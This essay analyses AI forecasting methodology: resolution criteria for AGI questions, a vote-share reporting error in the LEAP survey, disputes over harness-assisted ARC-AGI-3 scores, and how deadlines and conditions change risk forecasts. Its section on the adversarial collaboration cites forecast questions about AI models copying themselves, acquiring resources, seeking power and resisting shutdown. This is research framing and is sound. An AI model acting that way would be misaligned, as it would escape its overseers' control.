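A straight line between the superforecasters' two Bostrom forecasts reaches 50% in about 2077, 17 years after their date for the four tests. The experts' line reaches 50% in about 2056, ten years after their date for the tests. Both groups seem to have expected Bostrom to be harder to satisfy than the tests.

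The straight line also puts the superforecasters at about 42% on the Bostrom question by 2070, more than three times their 13% for AI that can replace human labour. The resolution criteria may not explain the whole gap, because only about 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, while 78 answered the follow-up survey, which offered no prizes and involved no group discussion.

The growth rule compares each year with the highest earlier year instead of the one just before, so that merely recovering from a slump doesn't count as rapid growth in the world economy. But the rule doesn't mention AI, so a boom with any other cause would count too.

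Respondents don't always forecast the event that the resolution criteria define. The follow-up survey used the growth rule twice, once as the definition of "transformative AI" with a 2070 deadline, and once without that label and with a 2100 deadline. An event can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070, yet the median forecasts from the 58 experts were 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. For the 23 AI specialists among them, the medians were 15% and 5%. If the same people answered both questions, at least some of them contradicted themselves. They may have reacted to the words "transformative AI" and paid less attention to the 15% growth that was supposed to define the term.

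### Metaculus's tests for AGI

Fixed tests leave less to a judge's taste. Metaculus's question about "weakly general" AI requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test like the one for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
- solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can interpret;
- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school exam, after seeing fewer than ten such exams in training;
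- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms.

The site's stricter question, about the first "general" AI, includes the model car and the longer Turing test described earlier.

Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026. At that time, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, with a 50% chance that it would arrive between September 2026 and November 2029. For general AI, the median was 8 November 2030, with a 50% chance that it would arrive between March 2028 and October 2036.

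The weaker question remains unresolved even though AI has achieved much harder things. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and beaten the game *Pokémon FireRed*, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The judge still needs evidence about four particular tests, even if a model with those abilities sounds at least weakly general.

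In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as passed. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) lists his evidence as GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But these are three different models, and the rule requires one system to pass all four. The rule also limits how many SAT exams can be in the training data, and a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten. AI companies have little reason to train a model within that limit or to run all four tests on it. The question could stay open for years after someone could have built a qualifying system.

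The Turing test part of Metaculus' AGI question depends on the Loebner Prize, a contest that last ran in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), a separate question with only five forecasters, resolved as "Ambiguous". The AGI question can still resolve without the prize because it requires only a similar test, but someone at Metaculus will have to decide what counts as similar.

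Other people worry that a system could pass the tests without being general. A user of Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly bet play money, created *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* for bets on whether a rigid system that can't develop new abilities will satisfy the stricter question. The market's estimate was 76%, but only seven people had traded. Its creator will settle it by deciding whether they feel comfortable calling the system that passes AGI, so the result again depends on one person's judgment.

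### The LEAP panel's vote

In LEAP's question about the three scenarios for 2030, many people decide how the question resolves. Members forecast how the panel itself would vote, and the experts' average forecast for rapid progress was 23%.

At first the Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a probability, saying in both its report and its online announcement that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. In November 2025 Bouchard objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. If an election model predicts that Joe Biden will win 55% of the national vote, his chance of winning the election could be 70%, 80% or 90%.

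titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, took up the objection in December 2025 in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. According to titotal, the institute had mixed up three questions.

| Question | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| What is the chance that progress will be rapid? | Implied by the report's main text |
| What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? | Implied by a footnote |
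| What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? | The survey |

titotal imagines someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. This person thinks the panel is 90% likely to pick "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% likely to pick it otherwise. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36.1%, by the same formula as for the escaped AI. The result doesn't depend on the panel leaning towards "rapid". If it had a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, the answer would be 28.4%, which is still above 23%.

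For the question in the survey, the 90% and 20% become shares of the panel, and the best answer depends on how the organisers score it. If they use squared error, a forecaster who answers x expects a penalty of:

0.23 × (90 − x)² + 0.77 × (20 − x)²

This is smallest at the weighted average of the two shares, again 36.1%. If they use absolute error, the expected penalty is:

0.23 × |90 − x| + 0.77 × |20 − x|

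Under absolute error, a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and raises their answer from 20% to 21% has a 23% chance of reducing their error by one point and a 77% chance of increasing it by one point, so their best answer is 20%. The best answer would stay at 20% for anyone who gave rapid progress less than a 50% chance, and jump to 90% for anyone who gave it more. LEAP used squared error, so someone who gave rapid progress a 23% chance should have answered 36%.

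titotal also gives the example in numbers of people, for an imaginary panel of 57 in which either 49 or 13 members choose "rapid". Those are 86% and 23% of the panel, so they don't quite match the 90% and 20%. They would make the best answers 37% and 23%, whereas titotal gives 35% and 20%. The slip doesn't affect the argument.

Bouchard illustrated the problem with a survey question that asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland has erupted again. Nearly all of them will know, so the result will be close to 0% or 100%, and Bouchard couldn't see how to get a probability from such a question. Scoring answers by squared error makes this possible, because the best answer is then the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If everyone will say yes after an eruption and nobody will say yes without one, that average equals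 the probability of an eruption. The institute's first interpretation of the 23% would therefore be right for a panel that always agreed and was always correct, if respondents knew to give an average. Anyone who gave the most likely result instead would answer 0% or 100%.

The panel will probably be divided, so nobody can recover the experts' beliefs from the 23% without knowing how they expected their colleagues to vote. Rearranging the formula gives p = (23% − f) / (h − f), where h is the share of votes they expected "rapid" to get in a rapid world and f is the share they expected otherwise. If they expected 90% and 20%, they gave rapid progress a 4% chance. If they expected 60% and 5%, they gave it a 33% chance. The reporting error could therefore have made the experts seem either more or less confident of rapid progress than they were.

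This assumes respondents answered the question as written, which titotal doubts. The text with the three scenarios ran to three and a half pages and didn't repeat the question at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question. The institute had also dropped a question on students' use of AI because many people had misinterpreted it. If most respondents simply gave their probability of rapid progress, the original "23% chance" would have been about right by accident.

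The institute corrected the three passages in the report and the announcement. The report now says the average expert expects 23% of panel members to say that the rapid scenario most closely matches the state of AI.

The institute defended asking forecasters to predict the panel's vote. It argued that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas a vote produces a number that can be used to score forecasts. Ezra Karger also argued that the panel as a whole deserves more trust than any one member. He gave the example of Bob, a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Researchers can still learn something useful by asking Bob how the others will vote, and they can reward him for accuracy. In reply, titotal argued that a single question can't separate Bob's opinion of AI from his opinion of the panel. Someone who expects half the votes to go to "rapid"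 may think rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel to judge it correctly, or may think the members will choose at random.

Forecasts need to be scored, which is a good reason to ask about the panel's vote, but it doesn't justify asking only about the vote. titotal suggested adding a plain, unscored question about the chance of rapid progress, and asking separately what share of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened. The answers would let researchers distinguish doubts that AI will progress rapidly from doubts that the panel would recognise it, though the extra questions would lengthen the survey.

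Karger said the error had no large effect on the report, because each of its five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate the rest of the report. But only about two to five of the report's 18 questions concerned AI progress in general, and the announcement had cited the affected one twice.

For its 2026 question about AGI, LEAP asked members for the chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. This avoided part of the problem because the answer was a probability, but it still depended on how members expected their colleagues to judge.

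### Whether AI has solved ARC-AGI-3

Even a test with a numerical score can leave room for argument. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

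In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It used an adapter that keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. On the standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes, it scored 70.3%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

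Suppose forecasters had been asked, "Will an AI system score at least 95% on ARC-AGI-3 by December 2026?" The answer would depend on details that a question writer could easily have left out.

| Which results count | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Any software around the model, on the public games | 99%, in summer 2026 | Yes |
| The AI company's own memory features, on games kept from the public | 99.9% in September, 100% in November | Yes |
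| The standard setup, on games kept from the public | 81.2% | No |
| Entries in the annual prize competition, whose winning programs are open source and run offline | 72.56% | No |

Zeng and colleagues got the 99% with software that has the model write a program simulating each game, then plan its moves in the simulation. When a game went badly, they reran it with a stronger model and kept the better score. Some question writers would accept that as a fair use of AI, while others would call it a second attempt.

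The setup also affects which company appears to be ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record on the standard setup with 81.2%, 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Decoder explained that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI found that keeping the reasoning and condensing old material tripled the model's scores, and in one game the model solved all six levels. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, replied that it avoided company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

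By September ARC Prize was publishing both results. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% and 99.9% and says the two setups measure different things. The standard setup compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. A forecaster who cares about danger should probably prefer the adapter result, because people will use AI systems with their memory switched on, but someone who wants to know whether the model itself is improving has good reason to prefer the standard result. Someone writing a question in the spring of 2026 could hardly have specified which to use, since ARC Prize hadn't yet started reporting them separately.

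Even if a question says to follow the official rules, people might still dispute how it resolves. ARC Prize's published testing policy limits each run on the semi-private games to $10,000, but the organisation lists costs of $26,098 for GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% score and $18,817 for its 99.9% score. Unless the limit works differently for this test, someone who had bet against a high score could argue that neither result should count.

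Some question writers anticipate such arguments. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* is about RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Its rules limit spending on an AI system's computing power to what a human would be paid for the same work. The best of several attempts counts, because the humans who did the tasks could also see their scores as they worked. If the tasks were in a model's training data, Manifold can adjust or disqualify its score, so the outcome still depends partly on judgment.

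People also disagreed about what a high score on ARC-AGI-3 proved. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that OpenAI declared "the AGI era" because of the 99.9% score. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but didn't consider the model AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found the model impressive but denied that the score proved AGI. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and the question resolved as no. A similar question about GPT-6 Astra might have resolved as yes, but one judged by Bostrom, a set of tests or a panel could have resolved differently on the same day.

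### Arguments on prediction markets

Unclear criteria matter more when people have bet on the answer. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". Disputes sometimes arise because a rule is incomplete. In Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, an update listed 2023, 2024 and 2025 as qualifying years, but two traders later disagreed about whether a perfect score on the 2024 paper would count. One believed it wouldn't, because only the real 2025 contest could still produce a yes.

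While a dispute over the resolution criteria lasts, the market price mixes a forecast about AI with a forecast about the ruling. Suppose a trader gives AI a 90% chance of a gold medal if old papers count and a 70% chance if only the live contest does. If both readings seem equally likely, the trader should pay up to 80% of the full payout for a "yes" share. Another trader who is sure about the rule may pay the same price because they think AI's chance is 80%.

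A market can also lose the person who decides how it resolves, as happened when the creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account. Traders then had to discuss what to do with the market. One proposal was to copy another market's rule, which requires an AI system to pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. People who had bet based on the creator's idea of AGI would then have been betting on whether an AI system would pass that test.

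## How the deadline changes the answer

A later deadline gives an event more time to happen, so a consistent forecaster never gives it a lower probability by 2100 than by 2050. The gap between the two figures should depend on when the forecaster expects the danger to be greatest.

The simplest assumption is that the danger is the same every year. Write h for the yearly hazard, which is roughly the chance that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. The chance of getting through one year safely is exp(−h), and the chance of getting through T years is exp(−hT). The probability that the event happens within T years is therefore:

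P(T) = 1 − exp(−hT)

If the probability over a century is 5%, the constant annual hazard is h = −ln(0.95) / 100, or about 0.05%. Over four years, the same hazard gives a probability of 1 − exp(−0.002), or about 0.2%. Both figures follow from the same belief, but a government that plans one term at a time might find 0.2% reassuring, while a newspaper might put 5% in a headline.

Assuming a constant hazard is reasonable for asteroids but doubtful for AI. An AI system that could kill everyone presumably doesn't exist yet, so the hazard may be close to zero today and rise as systems become more capable. It may later fall, because people learn to control such systems or because any system that was going to turn on humanity would have done so early. When the hazard varies, hT in the formula becomes the sum of each year's hazard up to the deadline.

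Two forecasters who agree about the risk of extinction over 100 years can disagree about the risk over a shorter period. For example, both might give extinction a 5% chance within 100 years, but one assumes the same risk every year, while the other thinks all the danger will come between 10 and 30 years from now.

| Deadline | Constant hazard | All danger in years 10 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.2% | 0% |
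| 10 years | 0.5% | 0% |
| 30 years | 1.5% | 5% |
| 100 years | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 years | 40% | 5% |

With a 10-year deadline, the second forecaster seems unworried. With a 30-year deadline, they seem more than three times as worried as the first. A survey that used only a 100-year deadline would find that the two agreed, but with a 1,000-year deadline, the first seems eight times as worried as the second.

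Readers who convert a forecast from one deadline to another need to know how the forecaster expects the annual risk to change. The Delphi panel's 21.5% probability of catastrophic harm over five years would become 97% over 75 years if the annual risk stayed constant, but the panel made no forecasts beyond 2030.

### The 100-year version of the extinction question

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI directly tested whether a deadline changes answers. The question behind the 5% median had no time limit, and Grace and colleagues asked another 655 researchers the same question with the words "within the next 100 years" added. The median was again 5%, and the mean was 14.4%, compared with 16.2% without a deadline. The 1.8-point difference is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance, and the real effect could plausibly be anything from zero to about four points.

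One interpretation is that researchers expect nearly all the danger to come within a century. If so, the deadline excludes very little, and the two answers should be close. The survey's forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 fits this interpretation. Its forecast of a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116 fits less well, because someone who expects automation to take that long might also expect much of the danger to come after 2123.

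The other interpretation is that respondents paid little attention to the deadline. They may have turned a general sense of how dangerous AI is into a number without considering the time frame. People who received no deadline may also have assumed one, such as their children's lifetimes. The identical medians are weak evidence for either interpretation, because so many people answer in round numbers.

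AI researchers did take time into account in another part of the survey, where about 300 of them gave a median 20% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after HLMI, and 80% for 30 years after. They seem to have answered for both dates, which would have drawn their attention to the difference, whereas each person who answered the extinction question saw only one version. People who see both deadlines may still answer inconsistently when the questions are far apart or have different labels, as the tournament experts did when they gave very fast economic growth a lower chance by 2100 than by 2070.

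A 10-year version of the extinction question would help separate the two interpretations. Researchers who expect the danger later this century should give a much lower number, while those who ignore deadlines would answer 5% again. For now, quoting the survey as "a 5% chance this century" is defensible because the 100-year version also had a median answer of 5%.

Survey respondents were asked how much concern misinformation, inequality and other harms deserved over the next 30 years only. A slow-moving harm that becomes serious in 2070 would count for little in their answers, whereas extinction in 2070 would count in full under either version of the extinction question.

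### The tournament's forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave forecasts for three deadlines. Hadshar reports the median forecasts for AI and some other dangers. Extinction here means that fewer than 5,000 people remain alive, and catastrophe again means the rapid death of at least 10% of humanity.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
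|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
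| Extinction from natural causes | Superforecasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |

The superforecasters' three forecasts for natural dangers fit a constant annual risk almost exactly. Dividing each forecast by the number of years to its deadline gives about 0.00005% a year. If the annual risk of nuclear catastrophe were constant, their forecast of 4% by 2100 would imply 0.42% by 2030, close to the 0.50% they gave. For extinction from AI, the same calculation gives 0.04% by 2030, nearly 400 times their actual forecast. They evidently took account of the deadlines and expected the danger from AI to come later.

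The AI experts placed the risk of extinction from AI earlier in the century than the superforecasters did. The experts' medians imply a yearly risk of about 25 in a million up to 2030, 540 in a million between 2030 and 2050, and 390 in a million for the rest of the century. The superforecasters' medians imply a risk that rises throughout, from about 0.1 in a million to 15 and then 70 over the same periods. These are rough estimates, because the median for each deadline may come from a different person and only about 30 AI experts answered.

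The tournament's follow-up survey had a similar result. Participants estimated the chance of extinction if AGI arrived by 2070. Moving the deadline for extinction from 2100 to 2200 raised the superforecasters' median estimate from 1% to 3%, but the experts' only from 6% to 7%.

The deadline also affects which danger looks worst. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2100. Two reports using these forecasts could recommend opposite priorities if one covered risks this decade and the other covered risks this century.

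The deadline also affects how large the disagreement appears. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the experts as more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. The gap between their extinction forecasts does grow in percentage points, from 0.02 by 2030 to 2.6 by 2100. But the ratio shrinks, with the experts' forecast 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, 37 times by 2050 and 8 times by 2100.

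### Why organisers prefer near deadlines

When questions settle within a few years, forecasters can learn from their mistakes, and organisers can pay them for accuracy while the forecasters still remember their reasoning. The tournament's organisers rewarded accuracy against real events only on questions with deadlines up to 2030, and relied on metapredictions for later ones.

Researchers also have some idea of how reliable forecasters are when deadlines are near. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note that most evidence on human forecasting comes from geopolitical questions that settle within two years. In one large project, the average question stayed open for 214 days. They also cite a study in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat simple extrapolation on some kinds of question, but did much worse than when forecasting two years ahead. Nobody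 has comparable evidence for forecasts 75 years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to use the tournament to test whether people who are accurate about 2024 are also accurate about 2030 and 2050, but this will take decades.

Organisers often substitute near-term questions for distant ones. This works only if events in the next few years reveal a good deal about the long-term danger. One way to test that is to ask people who disagree about the risk by 2100 what they would believe in 2030 if they knew how a near-term question had turned out.

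### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Rosenberg and colleagues ran such a test in April and May 2023 and published the results in March 2024. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. The team recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the team expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

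The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their forecasts had hardly changed. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the growing political response to AI after GPT-4's release, which was unrelated to the project.

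The participants and organisers also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would narrow the disagreement, and came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked for more careful forecasts on four. Nearly all the questions had a 2030 deadline. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what they would think about the risk by 2100 if it happened.

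The best crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with one sceptic and one concerned participant, whom they call Blake and Yael. The question's effect on this pair was the median across the 121 possible pairs.

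| Outcome of the METR question | Blake's risk by 2100 | Yael's risk by 2100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| No | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A "yes" would widen the gap between Yael and Blake, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all, while a "no" would narrow it because Yael would become slightly less worried. Blake thought "yes" was 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into 22.17% by taking the geometric mean of the odds, and report that the gap would shrink in expectation from 22.7 points to 21.48, a fall of 1.22 points, or about 5%.

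The average of the two possible gaps, weighted by that probability, is 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, a fall of about one point. The published 21.48 seems to come from measuring a 5.35% reduction in disagreement on a logarithmic scale and applying that percentage to the original gap. By either calculation, the best question found would leave about 95% of the disagreement.

This is partly because a consistent person's forecast today already equals the average of the forecasts they might hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If Blake and Yael had agreed on the chance of a "yes", the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points, however much the answer mattered to Yael. It shrinks only because Yael thinks "yes" is about twice as likely as Blake does. The 5% therefore measures how much of their disagreement about 2100 comes from different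 expectations about this one event by 2030. The answer would still matter to Yael, whose forecast would move by at least 3.5 points either way.

The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much they can expect their forecasts to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%. The median sceptic would have raised their forecast tenfold, to 1%, after a "yes" on the METR question, but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance.

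### Wrong indicators or a disagreement about later events

The effect may be small because the organisers asked about the wrong events. Participants spent only ten minutes on most of the questions, and wording made a large difference. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with very different aims would all tend to seek power and resist being switched off. But a question about whether researchers would publish four examples of this did not change the median participant's forecast in either group, perhaps because, as one participant said, such examples are easy to produce. The METR question, which covered similar behaviour, was the best crux.

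The organisers didn't ask how people would react to several answers together. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the events are probably related, so nobody knows how much of the gap would remain if all the questions were settled. Ten answers that would each close 5% of the gap on their own would together close less than half of it if they gave much the same information. But several surprising answers might persuade someone who would explain away a single one.

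The concerned group and the sceptics also found different questions useful. The concerned group would have learned most from a change of mind among five well-known alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. The sceptics would have learned most from a change of mind among superforecasters. Some popular topics were of little use to either group. For example, the question of whether American economic growth will average at least 4% a year until 2030 had no value to the median participant on either side, measured by how much the answer was expected to change their forecast.

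Stronger evidence suggests that the disagreement is mainly about what happens after 2030. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". One sceptic said their view of the risk would differ substantially if the question were about the 22nd century or later.

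Giving a crux a later deadline doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The organisers also asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. This question was more informative for the concerned group than any of the 2030 questions, but it was almost useless for the sceptics, and in expectation the answer would have widened the gap between the groups. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

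The groups' forecasts were much closer together when the organisers extended the deadline to 3023 and asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in human wellbeing caused by AI.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
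| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of a bad outcome over the next thousand years for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. (The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median.) The concerned group's implied hazard falls from about 0.56% a year until 2100 to 0.05% a year in the following century, while the sceptics' rises slightly, from about 0.10% to 0.14%.

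In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger took this to mean that both groups worry about AI but disagree strongly about when it will become dangerous. That is a fair reading of the table, but the organisers had changed the event as well as the deadline. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by 2100, it was less than five times as high, and extending the deadline to 3023 reduced the ratio to 1.3. Most of the fall in the ratio therefore came from including less extreme outcomes. In percentage points, however, the wider definition increased the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer deadline reduced it, to 10.

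## Conditional questions and chains of smaller questions

Besides setting a deadline, organisers can ask respondents to assume that some other event happens first. Someone who doubts that machines will ever do every human task can still estimate how such machines would affect humanity. These estimates are conditional forecasts, but people often quote them without mentioning the assumption.

The rules of probability show how much difference this makes. Write A for a disaster, B for the assumed event, and P(A | B) for the probability of A if B happens:

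P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B)

Subtracting both sides from P(A | B) gives the error that comes from dropping the assumption:

P(A | B) − P(A) = P(not B) × [P(A | B) − P(A | not B)]

The error is small if B is almost certain, or if the disaster is about as likely without B as with it. It is large if B is unlikely and would change the risk a lot.

### Assumptions that go missing

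In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) "will at some point exist" before they judged its long-run effects. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI is 90% likely to exist one day, and gives an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance if it does and 2% if it doesn't. The researcher's unconditional forecast is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%, close to the 10% they would give under the survey's assumption. But the same researcher might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, and put the risk at 20% if it does and 8% if it doesn't. Their unconditional forecast is still 9.2%, but they would answer 20% if a survey told them to assume HLMI by 2030.

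According to the survey's abstract, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 10% or more, depending on the question. The share was 37.8% for the question that assumed HLMI and 41.2% to 51.4% for the three that did not. Combining them in one range probably does little harm if most researchers expect HLMI eventually.

The survey's 2047 date for HLMI assumes that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and this assumption matters more. Grace and colleagues include it in their abstract, but anyone who shortens the result to "50% by 2047" drops it. Suppose a respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 under this assumption, but also saw a 20% chance of a war or collapse that would delay it past that date. Their overall forecast would be only 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The assumption is also vague. Some respondents may have counted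 an international ban on advanced AI as a disruption to science and left it out of their forecasts, while others may have allowed for it.

At the Harvard event on AI risk, the organisers told the audience to assume "that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the later median as 70%, the middle of the range. The assumption can't explain the rise, because the wording was the same both times.

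Someone who answered 70% might have thought that governments had a 50% chance of intervening, and that intervention would cut the risk to 20%. Their unconditional forecast would then be 45%. The event was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is also a conditional forecast. A reader could agree with the title and still think extinction unlikely, because they expect that nobody will build superhuman AI.

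Assumptions can also lower estimates. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the estimated chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5% in the scenario without new measures and above 10% in the scenario with "pragmatic" measures. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a "one-in-five chance" without mentioning either scenario. An unconditional forecast would probably fall between the two figures, but to calculate it we would need to know how likely organisations are to take the measures.

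### When the LEAP panel expects AGI

The LEAP experts' median date of 2050 for AGI applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert thought this 80% likely. The Forecasting Research Institute explains the condition in its text but leaves it out of its heading, which refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". The summary of *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article comparing AGI forecasts, also gives the panel's median as 2050 without the condition.

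To find the unconditional forecast for a given year, multiply the conditional forecast by 80%.

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The panel's answers therefore imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50% / 80%). Since 62.5% is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), linear interpolation puts that date at about 2057.

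This is approximate because the 80% and the dates are separate medians, which may come from different people. Suppose three panel members put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 60%. If it comes before 2100, they put the chance that it comes by 2050 at 50%, 20% and 80%. Multiplying the two medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%. But the members' unconditional forecasts for 2050 are 47.5%, 16% and 48%, with a median of 47.5%. The institute could avoid the problem by converting each member's answers into an unconditional forecast before taking the median.

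The conversion widens the gap between the panel's forecast and the researchers' 2047 forecast for HLMI from three years to about ten. But the 2047 forecast is also conditional, and removing its condition would move it later too.

### The same questions with slow and rapid progress

Organisers can usefully ask the same question under several conditions. In the summer of 2026, LEAP members forecast the benefits of AI twice, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. The median forecasts for American life expectancy in 2100 were 85 years with slow progress and 95 years with rapid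 progress.

Forecasts of life satisfaction barely depended on the scenario. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most medians for 2040 were around 5.5 to 5.6 whatever the pace of AI. This is mildly reassuring about the method, because people who see two scenarios side by side might feel they should answer differently for each, and on this question they mostly gave similar answers.

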